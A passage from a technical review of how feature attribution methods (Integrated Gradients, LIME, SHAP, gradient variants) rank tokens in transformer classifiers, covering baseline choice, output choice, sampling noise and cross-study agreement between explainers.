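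The model's reaction to the mask token can change the ranking even when it is the same size at every position. In the earlier linear example, this uniform shift reversed the ranking by absolute size but left the signed order unchanged. If the reaction is stronger when some words are masked than others, as seems likely for a verb compared with an adverb, the signed order can change too.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to such scores with a simple case. Train a classifier on single words and explain it with the mask token. Every score then depends on the model's output for a lone mask token, which never occurred in the training data. That output comes largely from the starting weights and other training settings, and readers don't expect an explanation to reflect those. (The objection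 isn't that the scores are false. For one trained model, Hase and colleagues point out, replacing the word really did change the output.)

They tested five ways of removing tokens on BERT, a transformer from 2018 that much of this research uses, and its successor RoBERTa. They removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens at random and compared the accuracy that remained. Accuracy fell least when they used the mask token or blocked attention to the removed positions. On short film reviews, zero embeddings lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than mask tokens did. Replacing tokens with text from a language model regularly left accuracy more than 10 points below the best option, which is surprising because this text looks the most natural. However, accuracy is an imperfect measure here, because fluent new text can add evidence for another class without being out-of-distribution.

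Their remedy is to train the classifier on damaged copies as well. This raised accuracy on damaged text by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between placeholders, but lowered accuracy on intact text by 0.7 points. It also produces a different model, so it can't be used to explain a classifier already in use. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) keep the model unchanged and correct its logits with a fitted linear map. For a classifier with a single logit, one such map can only rescale and shift the output, so it doesn't change the order of LIME's or SHAP's scores for that logit. They recommend fitting a separate map for each share of removed words, which can change the order.

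Large language models have the same problem. *OmniTrace* (2026) reports that replacing a random text passage with average embeddings lowered log-probability by 1.70 nats per token, against 0.03 with blank tokens. This means a token kept about 18 percent of its original probability with average embeddings and 97 percent with blank tokens. The loss hardly depended on which passage was replaced, so a ranking computed that way would mostly measure the effect of the replacement. Even on BERT, the mask token was only among the least harmful options, which makes it hard to accept the claim in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) that a mask token introduces no such artefacts. The claim is more plausible for a model like Steerling-8B, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues trained throughout to reconstruct masked text (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language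 Models*, 2026).

### How far the baseline moves the ranking

For Integrated Gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the model's output at the baseline is near zero. They add that this check is not sufficient, because an image altered to fool the model can also produce a near-zero output.

Such measurements don't always favour the same baseline. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* reports an output of 0.08 for 50 mask tokens and 0.69 for 50 padding tokens. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) studied a model that judges whether a document is relevant to a query, and found that padding reduced the relevance signal to 0.21 of its original strength, while zero vectors reduced it to 0.67. The reasons given for preferring the mask token also conflict. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* argues that the padding embedding is untrained and might lie close to a real word by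 accident, while *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* suggests that training may have altered it.

The clearest evidence on rankings comes from Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. They inserted artificial tokens into training texts so that the tokens determined the label, and checked that the classifier relied on them. They then counted how many of the planted tokens each explainer ranked at the top. The table gives that share for Integrated Gradients on BERT, with only the baseline changed:

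| Planted tokens | Zero embedding | Mask token | Padding token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token, short film reviews | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Two tokens in a set order, short film reviews | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| One token, long film reviews | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| One token, Wikipedia comments | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.36 |

When one token is planted, the score is the share of texts in which that token ranked first. In the first row, changing the baseline from zero to padding therefore changed the top token in at least half of the texts. Padding was the best baseline in that row and the worst in the other three. These figures come from one trained model per task, so small differences mean little, but most of the differences here are large.

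The zero baseline also gave exactly the same shares as Input×Gradient on all nine tests, regardless of the number of steps. This may be because BERT normalises each token's summed embedding before anything else, so halving that embedding barely changes what the rest of the network receives.

LIME was less sensitive, but the choice of placeholder still affected its results. When two tokens determined the label only in combination, LIME found 88 percent of them in short reviews with the "unknown word" token as the placeholder and 62 percent with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suspect that the mask token does worse because fine-tuning never uses it.

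### Logit, probability or contrast

In a classifier with a single logit $\ell$, the probability is $p = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$. Converting the logit to a probability multiplies every token's gradient by the same factor, as in the two-class case discussed under saturation, so the plain gradient and Input×Gradient keep their rankings. Occlusion also keeps its signed order, because a lower logit always means a lower probability. LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients can change their rankings because they combine the model's behaviour at many inputs, and the conversion shrinks some of the differences between those inputs more than others.

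Take a made-up sentiment classifier in which "pleasant" adds 1 to the logit, "superb" adds 4, and "truly" adds 3 but only if "superb" is present. The logit is 0 for an empty text and 8 for all three words. The scores below are in the order "pleasant", "truly", "superb", with a zero baseline:

| Method | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 1, 3, 7 | 0.0003, 0.0010, 0.0023 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1, 1.5, 5.5 | 0.08, 0.05, 0.37 |
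| SHAP | 1, 1.5, 5.5 | 0.12, 0.005, 0.38 |
| LIME, default settings | 0.48, 1.76, 5.76 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.36 |

Every method ranks "truly" above "pleasant" when explaining the logit, but all except Input×Gradient rank "pleasant" higher when explaining the probability. "Truly" has an effect only after "superb" has raised the probability to 0.98, so it can add little more.

Bastings and colleagues found the same pattern in BERT. Switching from logits to probabilities made little difference to the plain gradient and Input×Gradient, but it reduced the share of single planted tokens that Integrated Gradients found with a mask-token baseline. That share fell from 0.71 to 0.48 in short reviews and from 0.69 to about 0.28 in Wikipedia comments.

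With several classes, even the plain gradient can change its order, because the probability of class $c$ depends on every logit:

$$\nabla p_c = p_c \Bigl( \nabla \ell_c - \sum_j p_j \nabla \ell_j \Bigr)$$

A token that raises all logits equally has a large gradient for each of them and none for any probability.

Contrasting two outputs deliberately removes the effects they share. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) gives the formulas for comparing a predicted word such as "has" with an alternative such as "have". Input×Gradient multiplies the embedding by the gradient of the difference between the two words' logits. For gradient length, the two gradients must be subtracted before the length is taken. If a token's gradient is (3, 0) for both words, its length is 3 for "has" alone and 0 for the contrast. If another token's gradient is (1, 0) for "has" and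 (−1, 0) for "have", its length is 1 for "has" alone and 2 for the contrast, so it ranks above the first token only in the contrast.

When the model is wrong, "the class" being explained could mean either the predicted class or the correct one. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares attribution scores for the model's top prediction with scores for the loss, which measures the error against the correct label. If a model misclassifies "Great movie for a great nap!" as positive, the first set of scores explains "positive" and the second explains "negative".

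*Contrast-CAT* (2025) counts it against a method if its token rankings for two classes correlate. That seems too strict for unsigned scores such as gradient length. In a two-class model the probabilities are $p$ and $1-p$, so their gradients differ only in sign, and gradient length must rank the tokens the same way for both classes.

### From a vector to one score

Gradient methods produce a number for each entry of a token's embedding, then combine these numbers into one score for the token. Suppose the entries of one token contribute 3, −3 and 0.5, and those of another contribute 1, 1 and 1. Adding them gives scores of 0.5 and 3, so the second token ranks first. Taking the vector length (the square root of the sum of squares) instead gives 4.27 and 1.73, so the first token ranks first. The ranking changes because contributions of opposite sign cancel in a sum but all increase the length.

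Both conventions are in use. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes taking a norm, a measure of length, as the common practice. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) uses the length to measure the absolute size of a contribution and would use the product of embedding and gradient where direction matters. For Integrated Gradients, only the sum preserves completeness.

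Summing the entries of a plain gradient is hard to justify, because the sum gives the slope in the direction where all entries of the embedding increase equally, and that direction has no particular meaning. The gradient's length gives the steepest slope in any direction. On BERT, Bastings and colleagues found 87 to 100 percent of the planted tokens using gradient lengths, but only 34 to 46 percent using the average of the entries, which ranks tokens exactly as the sum does. Computing the length from absolute values instead of squares made no difference.

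This result casts doubt on some earlier judgments. Hase and colleagues judged the plain gradient much worse than the other methods they tried, but they had summed its entries. They also used a different test, so summing may not fully explain the gradient's poor performance. Still, their result is weak evidence about gradient lengths.

### Words, word pieces and special tokens

When a tokenizer splits a word, the pieces can get scores of opposite sign. If "un" scores −0.5 and "loading" scores 0.6, adding them gives "unloading" 0.1, while taking the score with the larger absolute value gives 0.6. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that adding can dilute scores this way but calls it uncommon. Unsigned scores can't cancel, so they only accumulate when added. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) sums gradient norms over all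 the tokens in a passage, which favours long passages.

With deletion methods, a word scored as a unit can get a different score from the sum of its pieces' scores. In the earlier model $0.5a + bcd$, SHAP gives $a$ a score of 0.5 and the other tokens $1/3$ each. Suppose $b$ and $c$ are pieces of one word. Their scores add up to $2/3$, so the word ranks first. If SHAP instead removes the word as a whole, the product has only two factors, so the word and $d$ get 0.5 each and tie with $a$.

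Transformer inputs also include special tokens, such as the classification token and the separator. Gradient methods score these tokens unless they are explicitly excluded. Bastings and colleagues kept them in every copy of the input that LIME used, so LIME gave them no score. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) keeps their real embeddings in the baseline, so Integrated Gradients gives them no score either. If one explainer's top five includes two special tokens and the other's excludes them, the two lists share at most three tokens. Their Jaccard index then cannot exceed 0.43, even if both explainers rank the words identically.

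In models that generate text, the ranking also depends on whether the tokens already written can receive credit. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every token can receive credit for "noir", much of it goes to "Le chien est", since those words help predict the next one, but if only the prompt can, the credit goes mainly to "black". On 120 general-knowledge questions, Integrated Gradients gave 29 percent of the total attribution to the model's own earlier tokens and 25 percent to the question. Nguyen warns against concluding from such figures that the prompt mattered little, because they concern only the choice of the next token.

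### Sampling noise

LIME and KernelSHAP draw masks at random, so two runs with identical settings can give different rankings. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) ran KernelSHAP on a fine-tuned BERT five times for each of 500 restaurant reviews, changing only the random seed. They replaced removed tokens with padding. They repeated this with 500 sentence pairs from a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

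| Masks per text | Rank correlation between runs, reviews | Shared tokens in top five, reviews | Seconds per review | Rank correlation between runs, sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 | 0.06 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 | 0.24 |
| 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33.4 | 0.52 |
| 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123.3 | 0.76 |

The first three rows use the sample sizes that Yang and colleagues found typical in earlier work. At 200 masks, two runs on the same review shared about one of their top five tokens. Agreement was lower for longer texts, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens. With 25 masks, the scores from different seeds barely differed on average, yet their order was close to random.

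Averaging over 25 random orders of adding tokens was steadier, with a correlation of 0.84 on the reviews. But it was slow, taking 184 seconds per review, because each order requires about one model run per token.

This noise limits how closely KernelSHAP's attributions can match any others. If the errors in two runs are independent, the correlation between one run and the exact Shapley values is roughly the square root of the correlation between the runs. At 200 masks, the correlation with the exact values is about 0.4, so even a gradient method that reproduced those values perfectly would appear to disagree badly with KernelSHAP.

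Bastings and colleagues varied the number of altered copies LIME uses. The share of planted pairs found in long film reviews rose from 0.44 with 100 copies to 0.70 with 1,000, and then only to 0.71 with 3,000. About 1,000 copies therefore seems enough for texts of a few hundred words, although the study did not measure how much repeated runs differ. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* used 500 copies for texts of up to 512 words. On a text with more than 500 distinct words, the regression would have more unknowns than data points and would need the penalty term to have a unique solution.

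Integrated Gradients has no random element, but too few steps can distort its scores. On BERT, increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 mattered only when attributing probabilities with a mask-token baseline, and only when two tokens together determined the label.

### Comparing the families on equal terms

These settings can decide which family of methods appears to do better. In one test, Bastings and colleagues planted two tokens in a set order in short reviews and measured what share of them each method found. LIME found 77 percent. Integrated Gradients found 14 percent with a padding baseline and 71 percent with a mask-token baseline. The plain gradient found 42 percent when they averaged its entries and 100 percent when they used its length. A study using the same classifier and texts could therefore report that LIME is far ahead of gradient methods or clearly behind them.

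A difference in ranking is evidence about the method families only if the settings match or the study varies them on purpose. A study comparing KernelSHAP with Integrated Gradients, for example, can use the mask token as the reference for both, explain the same logit, sum the embedding entries, score the same units and leave special tokens in place. KernelSHAP also needs enough masks that the rankings from two seeds agree much better with each other than with the Integrated Gradients ranking. Some settings have no counterpart in the other method. The plain gradient, for example, uses no baseline. In that case, the study can run the deletion method with several placeholders and check whether rankings differ more between the families than between placeholders.

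## How much explainers agree on the same transformer

Published comparisons of explainers seldom match every setting. Sarpong and Commey think it would be strange if a plain gradient and KernelSHAP agreed, since the two methods compute different quantities. But many people treat explainers as interchangeable, and the size of the difference matters to them whatever its cause.

### An LSTM, then a transformer

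Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists, and 88 percent said they almost always use several explainers on the same prediction, while 84 percent had often seen explainers disagree. The interviews did not focus on transformers. For their text experiment, Krishna and colleagues trained an LSTM rather than a transformer to sort news articles by topic. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text one token at a time.

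Researchers explained one transformer's predictions with LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods, and compared the 11 words each method ranked highest, a quarter of the average text. The gradient-based methods correlated more with one another than with LIME or KernelSHAP. The plain gradient and Input×Gradient, for example, shared 61 percent of their top words, while two random sets of 11 words from a 44-word text would share 25 percent on average.

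One of their measures, rank agreement, makes the disagreement look worse than it is. It is the share of top words that two explainers put in exactly the same position, and it was below 0.1 for most pairs. Random orderings of 44 words would score about 0.02. Two lists of 11 top words would score zero if one were the other shifted down by one place, even though they would share ten words.

Whether methods from the same family agreed also depended on the data. On images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which are both gradient-based. LIME and KernelSHAP scored large patches of the image, while the gradient methods scored single pixels, so the size of the scored units may explain this difference better than the method family does.

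In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely and colleagues ran the same explainers on an LSTM and a transformer, DistilBERT, which is a smaller version of BERT. They compared LIME with 1,000 altered copies of each text, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP, DeepSHAP and attention scores, using padding tokens as the baseline where a method needed one. Two of their five datasets contain film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and three contain pairs of sentences to compare. On each dataset, they explained 500 texts for each of three training runs. The table averages their Kendall's tau values over the five datasets.

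| Pair of explainers | LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Attention and LIME | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Attention and Integrated Gradients | 0.17 | 0.13 |

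On DistilBERT, only variants of the same method agree even moderately. LIME and Integrated Gradients rank 59 percent of token pairs in the same order, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

Similar explanation methods agree more with each other on the LSTM, but not on DistilBERT. On the LSTM, Integrated Gradients agrees more with DeepLIFT, which also works backward through the network, than with LIME. On DistilBERT, it agrees slightly more with LIME, both on average and on three of the five datasets.

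The LSTM results fit the theory fairly well. Agreement between LIME and Integrated Gradients was 0.65 and 0.50 on the two sets of film reviews, but only 0.21 to 0.33 on sentence pairs. A small network that counts words of praise may be close to a sum of one term per token, and the two methods agree on such a sum if their baselines match. A contradiction between two sentences, however, depends on words in both. DistilBERT showed no such split between reviews and sentence pairs. Its highest agreement between the two methods, 0.29, was on short reviews, and its lowest, 0.11, was on long ones.

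The low agreement between GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP surprised Neely and colleagues, who regard them as two implementations of SHAP, although GradientSHAP is closer to Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP to DeepLIFT. The 0.48 agreement between Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP is more puzzling, because the two should agree almost perfectly if they share a single baseline and GradientSHAP samples enough points. GradientSHAP's sampling noise probably accounts for much of that gap. It can't explain the 0.17 agreement between Integrated Gradients and LIME, although LIME adds noise of its own.

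### Five explainers on medical abstracts

Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues studied a larger and more recent transformer, DeBERTa-v3, with about 400 million parameters. They did not train it on their task. They gave it a medical abstract and five short descriptions of each of five disease categories, and had it estimate how likely the abstract was to imply each description. The category with the highest average estimate was the model's prediction.

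The study compared SHAP, LIME, occlusion, Input×Gradient and Attention×Gradient on one correctly classified abstract from each category, selecting the 20 tokens with the largest absolute scores. Attention×Gradient multiplies the last-layer attention weight linking the classification token to each other token by the derivative of the output with respect to that weight.

The mean Jaccard index over all pairs and abstracts was 0.27. These are the averages for each pair:

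| | LIME | Occlusion | Input×Gradient | Attention×Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| LIME | | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Occlusion | | | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Input×Gradient | | | | 0.30 |

No pair averages even one third. Someone who replaced any of these explainers with another would see mostly different tokens.

The exact number of tokens two explainers shared is hard to determine because some lists must have contained fewer than 20 distinct tokens, perhaps because repeated words counted once. SHAP and LIME scored 0.529 on the cardiovascular abstract, the highest value in the study. With lists of at most 20 tokens, that score is possible only if the two shared 9 tokens out of 17 in total, which means they averaged 13 distinct tokens each. The mean of 0.27 therefore probably represents fewer shared tokens than the 8 or 9 that full lists would imply.

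Agreement also varied between abstracts. The average over the ten pairs was 0.33 for neoplasms (tumours), 0.30 for digestive diseases, 0.28 for cardiovascular diseases, 0.24 for diseases of the nervous system and 0.17 for general pathological conditions. All five explainers selected "metastatic" in the neoplasm abstract and "liver" in the digestive one, but they had no token in common in the general abstract.

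### Whether agreement follows the family

Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues conclude that explainers from the same family agree most. They found the highest average agreement between SHAP and LIME (0.31) and between Input×Gradient and Attention×Gradient (0.30), and the lowest between SHAP and Attention×Gradient (0.19).

The conclusion depends on where occlusion belongs. The paper's abstract groups it with Input×Gradient as "deep-learning-specific", and the methods section gives it a category of its own. Yet occlusion is perturbation-based, like LIME and SHAP, and grouping it with them gives this comparison:

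| Abstract | Among SHAP, LIME and occlusion | Between these three and the two internal methods | Input×Gradient with Attention×Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neoplasms | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Digestive | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Nervous system | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Cardiovascular | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| General | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Mean | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The perturbation-based methods agree with each other no more than with the methods that use the model's internals. This result depends on the general abstract. Without it, mean agreement would be 0.31 among the perturbation-based methods and 0.27 between the two groups, which would look like a slight tendency for methods of the same type to agree more.

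Agreement between individual pairs is no steadier across abstracts. SHAP and occlusion have the highest agreement of all ten pairs on the neoplasm abstract (0.50) and the lowest on the digestive one (0.11). The strongest support for the family claim is that SHAP agrees more with LIME than with Attention×Gradient, but this holds in three of the five abstracts, with a tie in one and the reverse in the other.

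Occlusion agrees slightly more with Input×Gradient (0.29), which also measures a single change from the full text, than with SHAP (0.25) or LIME (0.23). But five abstracts are too few to establish either this pattern or the family effect.

The two methods also explained different outputs, and only occlusion used a mask token, so even a clear gap between the families would have had several possible causes.

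### Whether agreement follows accuracy

The same study reports that agreement "directly tracks" predictive performance. The classifier correctly identified 86 percent of neoplasm abstracts, 84 percent of cardiovascular, 77 percent of digestive and 75 percent of nervous-system abstracts, but only 6 percent of general ones. Ranking the categories by agreement gives the same order, except that digestive and cardiovascular are swapped.

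However, the accuracy figures come from 1,000 abstracts per category, while the agreement figures come from only one. The researchers picked that abstract because it contained clear clinical terms, so it may not be typical. This is an especially serious problem for the general category, where the model classified only about 60 of the 1,000 abstracts correctly. The chosen abstract was one of those, so the low agreement of 0.17 was measured on a correct prediction, not on the errors that make the category's accuracy so low.

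Outside the general category, accuracy varies only from 75 to 86 percent and mean agreement only from 0.24 to 0.33. Agreement between pairs of explainers varies more, from 0.19 to 0.50 within the neoplasm abstract alone. Differences in length could also affect agreement, because they change the overlap expected by chance.

It is plausible that explainers agree more when the model is more confident. If one word dominates a prediction, most explainers should find it, and if many words contribute a little, small differences between methods can reorder them. A convincing test would need explanations of many abstracts per category, both correctly and incorrectly classified, and would compare the agreement on each with the model's confidence in that prediction. If the link held up, low agreement could serve as a warning sign for individual predictions, but five hand-picked abstracts are not enough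 to recommend that use.

### A larger comparison on sentence pairs

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, compared explainers on a DistilBERT model they trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The comparison covered about 9,800 sentence pairs, which averaged 21 tokens each.

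One measure of agreement takes every token that at least one explainer selects, computes the share of explainers that select it, and averages these shares. For two explainers, this equals $(1+J)/2$, where $J$ is the Jaccard index. Two lists with no tokens in common therefore score 0.5, and a score of 0.61 corresponds to a Jaccard index of only 0.22.

In a 2024 paper using the same model and data, Kamp and colleagues measured how much agreement to expect by chance, which most such studies don't do. They shuffled each explainer's scores within every text and measured how well the original scores agreed with the shuffled ones. The table converts their results to Jaccard indices. The "lowest" and "highest" columns give each explainer's agreement with the least and the most similar of the other five.

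| Explainer | Shuffled copy | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| LIME | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Plain gradient | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Integrated Gradients × Input | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Partition SHAP and LIME agree far more than any other pair. This is the clearest sign in any of these studies that explainers from the same family agree more on a transformer, but it covers only the perturbation-based family. The plain gradient's closest match must be Partition SHAP or LIME, because no other gradient-based explainer reaches an agreement of 0.36 with any explainer. Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient agree with every other explainer, including each other, at about the level of chance. Krishna and colleagues found the opposite on their LSTM, where the gradient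 methods agreed with each other more than the perturbation-based methods did.

The gradient methods may have done poorly partly because of their settings. The study lists Integrated Gradients with and without multiplication by the input. The standard definition already includes such a multiplication, so the row labelled "× Input", which does somewhat better, is probably closer to it.

The rule for selecting tokens also affects agreement. Kamp and colleagues took the tokens with the highest scores, not the largest absolute scores, so a token that counts strongly against the predicted class drops out of the list. In the "nap" example, the rule would exclude the second "great", which has LIME's largest absolute score. The plain gradient loses no tokens this way because it has no negative scores. If the signs of Input×Gradient are unreliable on DistilBERT, the rule could discard many of that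 method's important tokens.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), which also used short film reviews, does report a family effect. Integrated Gradients and another gradient-based method correlated strongly with each other and moderately with SHAP, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80 for the three pairs. The methods scored 116 internal features rather than tokens. These features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into many features that are mostly inactive. The agreement is much higher than Neely and colleagues found for tokens on DistilBERT. Features deep in the network may be easier to score consistently than input tokens because fewer layers separate them from the output, but the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

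The evidence on generative language models is less direct. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) examines whether a model's written explanation relies on the same input tokens as its answer. It used LIME and a layer-based version of Integrated Gradients to rank the same candidate explanations for 10,880 commonsense questions. The two methods chose the same top explanation about 20 percent of the time. Whether that is low depends on the number of candidates, since two random choices from a set of five would match equally often. The figure also can't be compared with the Jaccard indices above, because the methods were ranking explanations rather than tokens.

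In another experiment in that paper, the researchers fine-tuned models to make their explanations more consistent with their answers as measured by one method, then measured the result with others. Training with LIME brought little improvement under Integrated Gradients, and vice versa. When they tested the models with KernelSHAP, the gains were still largely limited to the method used for training. KernelSHAP and LIME both fit a linear model to masked copies of a text, so if methods in the same family strongly tended to agree, some of the gains from training with LIME should have appeared under KernelSHAP too.

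The results don't support a general rule that methods of the same family agree, so family is a poor guide to whether two explainers will pick the same tokens. Partition SHAP and LIME agreed well on DistilBERT, and gradient methods agreed on an LSTM and on internal features. But on DistilBERT, gradient methods agreed with each other only when one was a variant of the other, and there are too few DeBERTa-v3 results to draw a conclusion.

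### Rank correlation and the top tokens

Two explainers can highlight the same words for users even when their rank correlation is low. Kendall's tau gives equal weight to every pair of tokens, and in a long text most pairs consist of two tokens that hardly matter.

If two explainers rank the same five tokens highest in a 50-token text, in the same order, but rank the other 45 at random, they agree on the order of some token pairs only by chance. Of the 1,225 pairs, they agree on all 235 that include a top-five token and, on average, on half of the other 990. The expected tau is $235/1225 = 0.19$, slightly more than LIME and Integrated Gradients reached on DistilBERT. In a 200-token text it would be 0.05.

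In one film review from *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, almost every method highlighted the word "technically" and the heatmaps looked broadly similar, but the average tau was 0.01.

This can't explain all of the disagreement on DistilBERT. Neely and colleagues also computed Pearson correlations, which use the scores themselves and so depend heavily on the largest ones, and got similar results. If the explainers had usually agreed on a few dominant tokens, the Pearson correlations should have been clearly higher.

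Top-k agreement has the opposite weakness, because it ignores order within the list. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit-risk models that use tabular data, found that SHAP and LIME shared 80 percent of their top ten features overall, but tau was 0.43 and LIME's top feature ranked eleventh for SHAP. Despite the high overlap, someone who needs the single most important reason for a refused loan would get a different answer from each method.

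### How the number of tokens changes the result

A larger $k$ raises the overlap expected by chance. In a text of 21 tokens, two random lists of four tokens have an average Jaccard index of about 0.12. The average rises to 0.32 for lists of ten and 0.56 for lists of 15. Partition SHAP and LIME also had an index of 0.56, but with much shorter lists. Agreement figures for different values of $k$, or for texts of different lengths, are therefore comparable only if each is reported with its chance level.

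Kamp and colleagues found that the choice of $k$, the length of the lists being compared, affects some pairs of explainers more than others. Partition SHAP and LIME had their largest lead in agreement over the other pairs at small $k$, and pairs with low or medium agreement improved as $k$ grew. Agreement can instead fall with $k$ under measures that require matching positions. On a table of criminal records, Krishna and colleagues found that rank agreement fell as $k$ increased, because a longer list contains more positions that have to match.

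The number of top features included varies widely. The data scientists in the interviews typically look at the top five to ten, so the DeBERTa-v3 study's list of 20 tokens is long by their standards. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues report that lists of 5 or 10 made the results more variable, and that lists of 50 or 100 added filler words without changing the overall pattern much.

Kamp and colleagues proposed setting $k$ separately for each explainer and text. Their rule selects a token if its score is above the text's average and higher than the scores of both neighbours, so a run of adjacent high-scoring tokens counts once.

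The benefit was small. The rule raised agreement for Input×Gradient by 0.10 on their scale compared with a fixed $k$ of 1. Compared with a $k$ of 4, the average number of words that people marked as important, the gain was 0.02, and above 5 it disappeared. Part of the gain comes from longer lists. The rule selected 7.3 tokens per text for Integrated Gradients and 6.8 for Input×Gradient, against 4.5 for Partition SHAP. In the 2024 paper's comparison with shuffled copies, neither gradient method reliably beat chance under this rule. Kamp and colleagues then replaced the average of all scores with the average of the positive scores. This shortened the lists to about 3.5 tokens for both methods, and every explainer then agreed with the others more than with its shuffled copy, which is better evidence of real agreement than the original gain.

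Kamp and colleagues' most hopeful result is that explainers agree better on phrases than on individual tokens, but most of the apparent improvement comes from phrases being easier to match by chance. If two explainers count as agreeing when they select any token in the same phrase, even if one selects "the" and the other "ships", average agreement rises from 0.61 to 0.69 on their scale. They compare these figures with chance levels of 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for phrases. However, those chance levels were calculated for lists of exactly four tokens, while 0.61 and 0.69 come from the longer lists of the peak rule. The shuffled copies, which use the same rule, average 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases, so agreement exceeds chance by about 0.03 in both cases.

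## Which words and positions each explainer favours

Random differences between explainers would average out over thousands of texts, leaving them all selecting the same kinds of tokens. A consistent preference, such as for full stops or the start of the text, would remain. Such preferences are hard to prove with ordinary text, because an explainer that keeps selecting the first word may be correctly identifying a word the model relies on.

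### Random sequences with random labels

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, avoided this problem by generating sequences of 20 tokens and labelling them at random, so that no token or position carries any information about the label. One dataset mixes periods and commas, another mixes "the", "table" and periods, and the third puts distinct punctuation marks in random order. On each dataset, they trained BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 successor, with ten random seeds. As expected, the classifiers did no better than guessing.

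They then ran six explainers from the ferret library and recorded only the highest-scoring token in each sequence. For each explainer, they counted how often that token appeared at each position and how often it was each word or punctuation mark, which gave two distributions.

They compared these distributions in three ways. The average distance between the distributions from different seeds shows how much a preference changes when the model is the same but the training run is not. The distance between the pooled distribution of all ten seeds and a uniform one shows how strong the preference is. The average distance from the other five explainers shows how unusual it is. All three use the Jensen-Shannon distance, which for two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with midpoint $M$ is

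$$D(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i}}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i + q_i}{2}$$

The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose an explainer favours one position out of 20, and the other 19 are equally likely to have the top token. At a distance of 0.07 from uniform, the favoured position has the top token in about 9 percent of the texts, compared with 5 percent by chance. At 0.53 the share is 60 percent, and at 0.66 it is about 76 percent.

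The table gives the distance from uniform over positions, for BERT and then for ModernBERT.

| Explainer | Periods and commas | "The", "table" and periods | Distinct marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 0.26 / 0.26 | 0.19 / 0.22 | 0.23 / 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.23 / 0.07 | 0.15 / 0.12 | 0.24 / 0.03 |
| Plain gradient | 0.53 / 0.66 | 0.39 / 0.24 | 0.44 / 0.05 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.37 / 0.36 | 0.18 / 0.11 | 0.30 / 0.05 |
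| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.07 | 0.23 / 0.04 |
| Integrated Gradients × Input | 0.31 / 0.34 | 0.17 / 0.11 | 0.31 / 0.09 |

The plain gradient has the strongest position preference in five of the six cases. On ModernBERT with periods and commas, its top token is usually the first one. Two common scores based on removing tokens did not detect this preference. With distinct marks, the plain gradient has almost no position preference on ModernBERT, but it favours certain marks regardless of where they appear. Its distance from uniform over the marks is 0.56, the largest word preference in the experiment.

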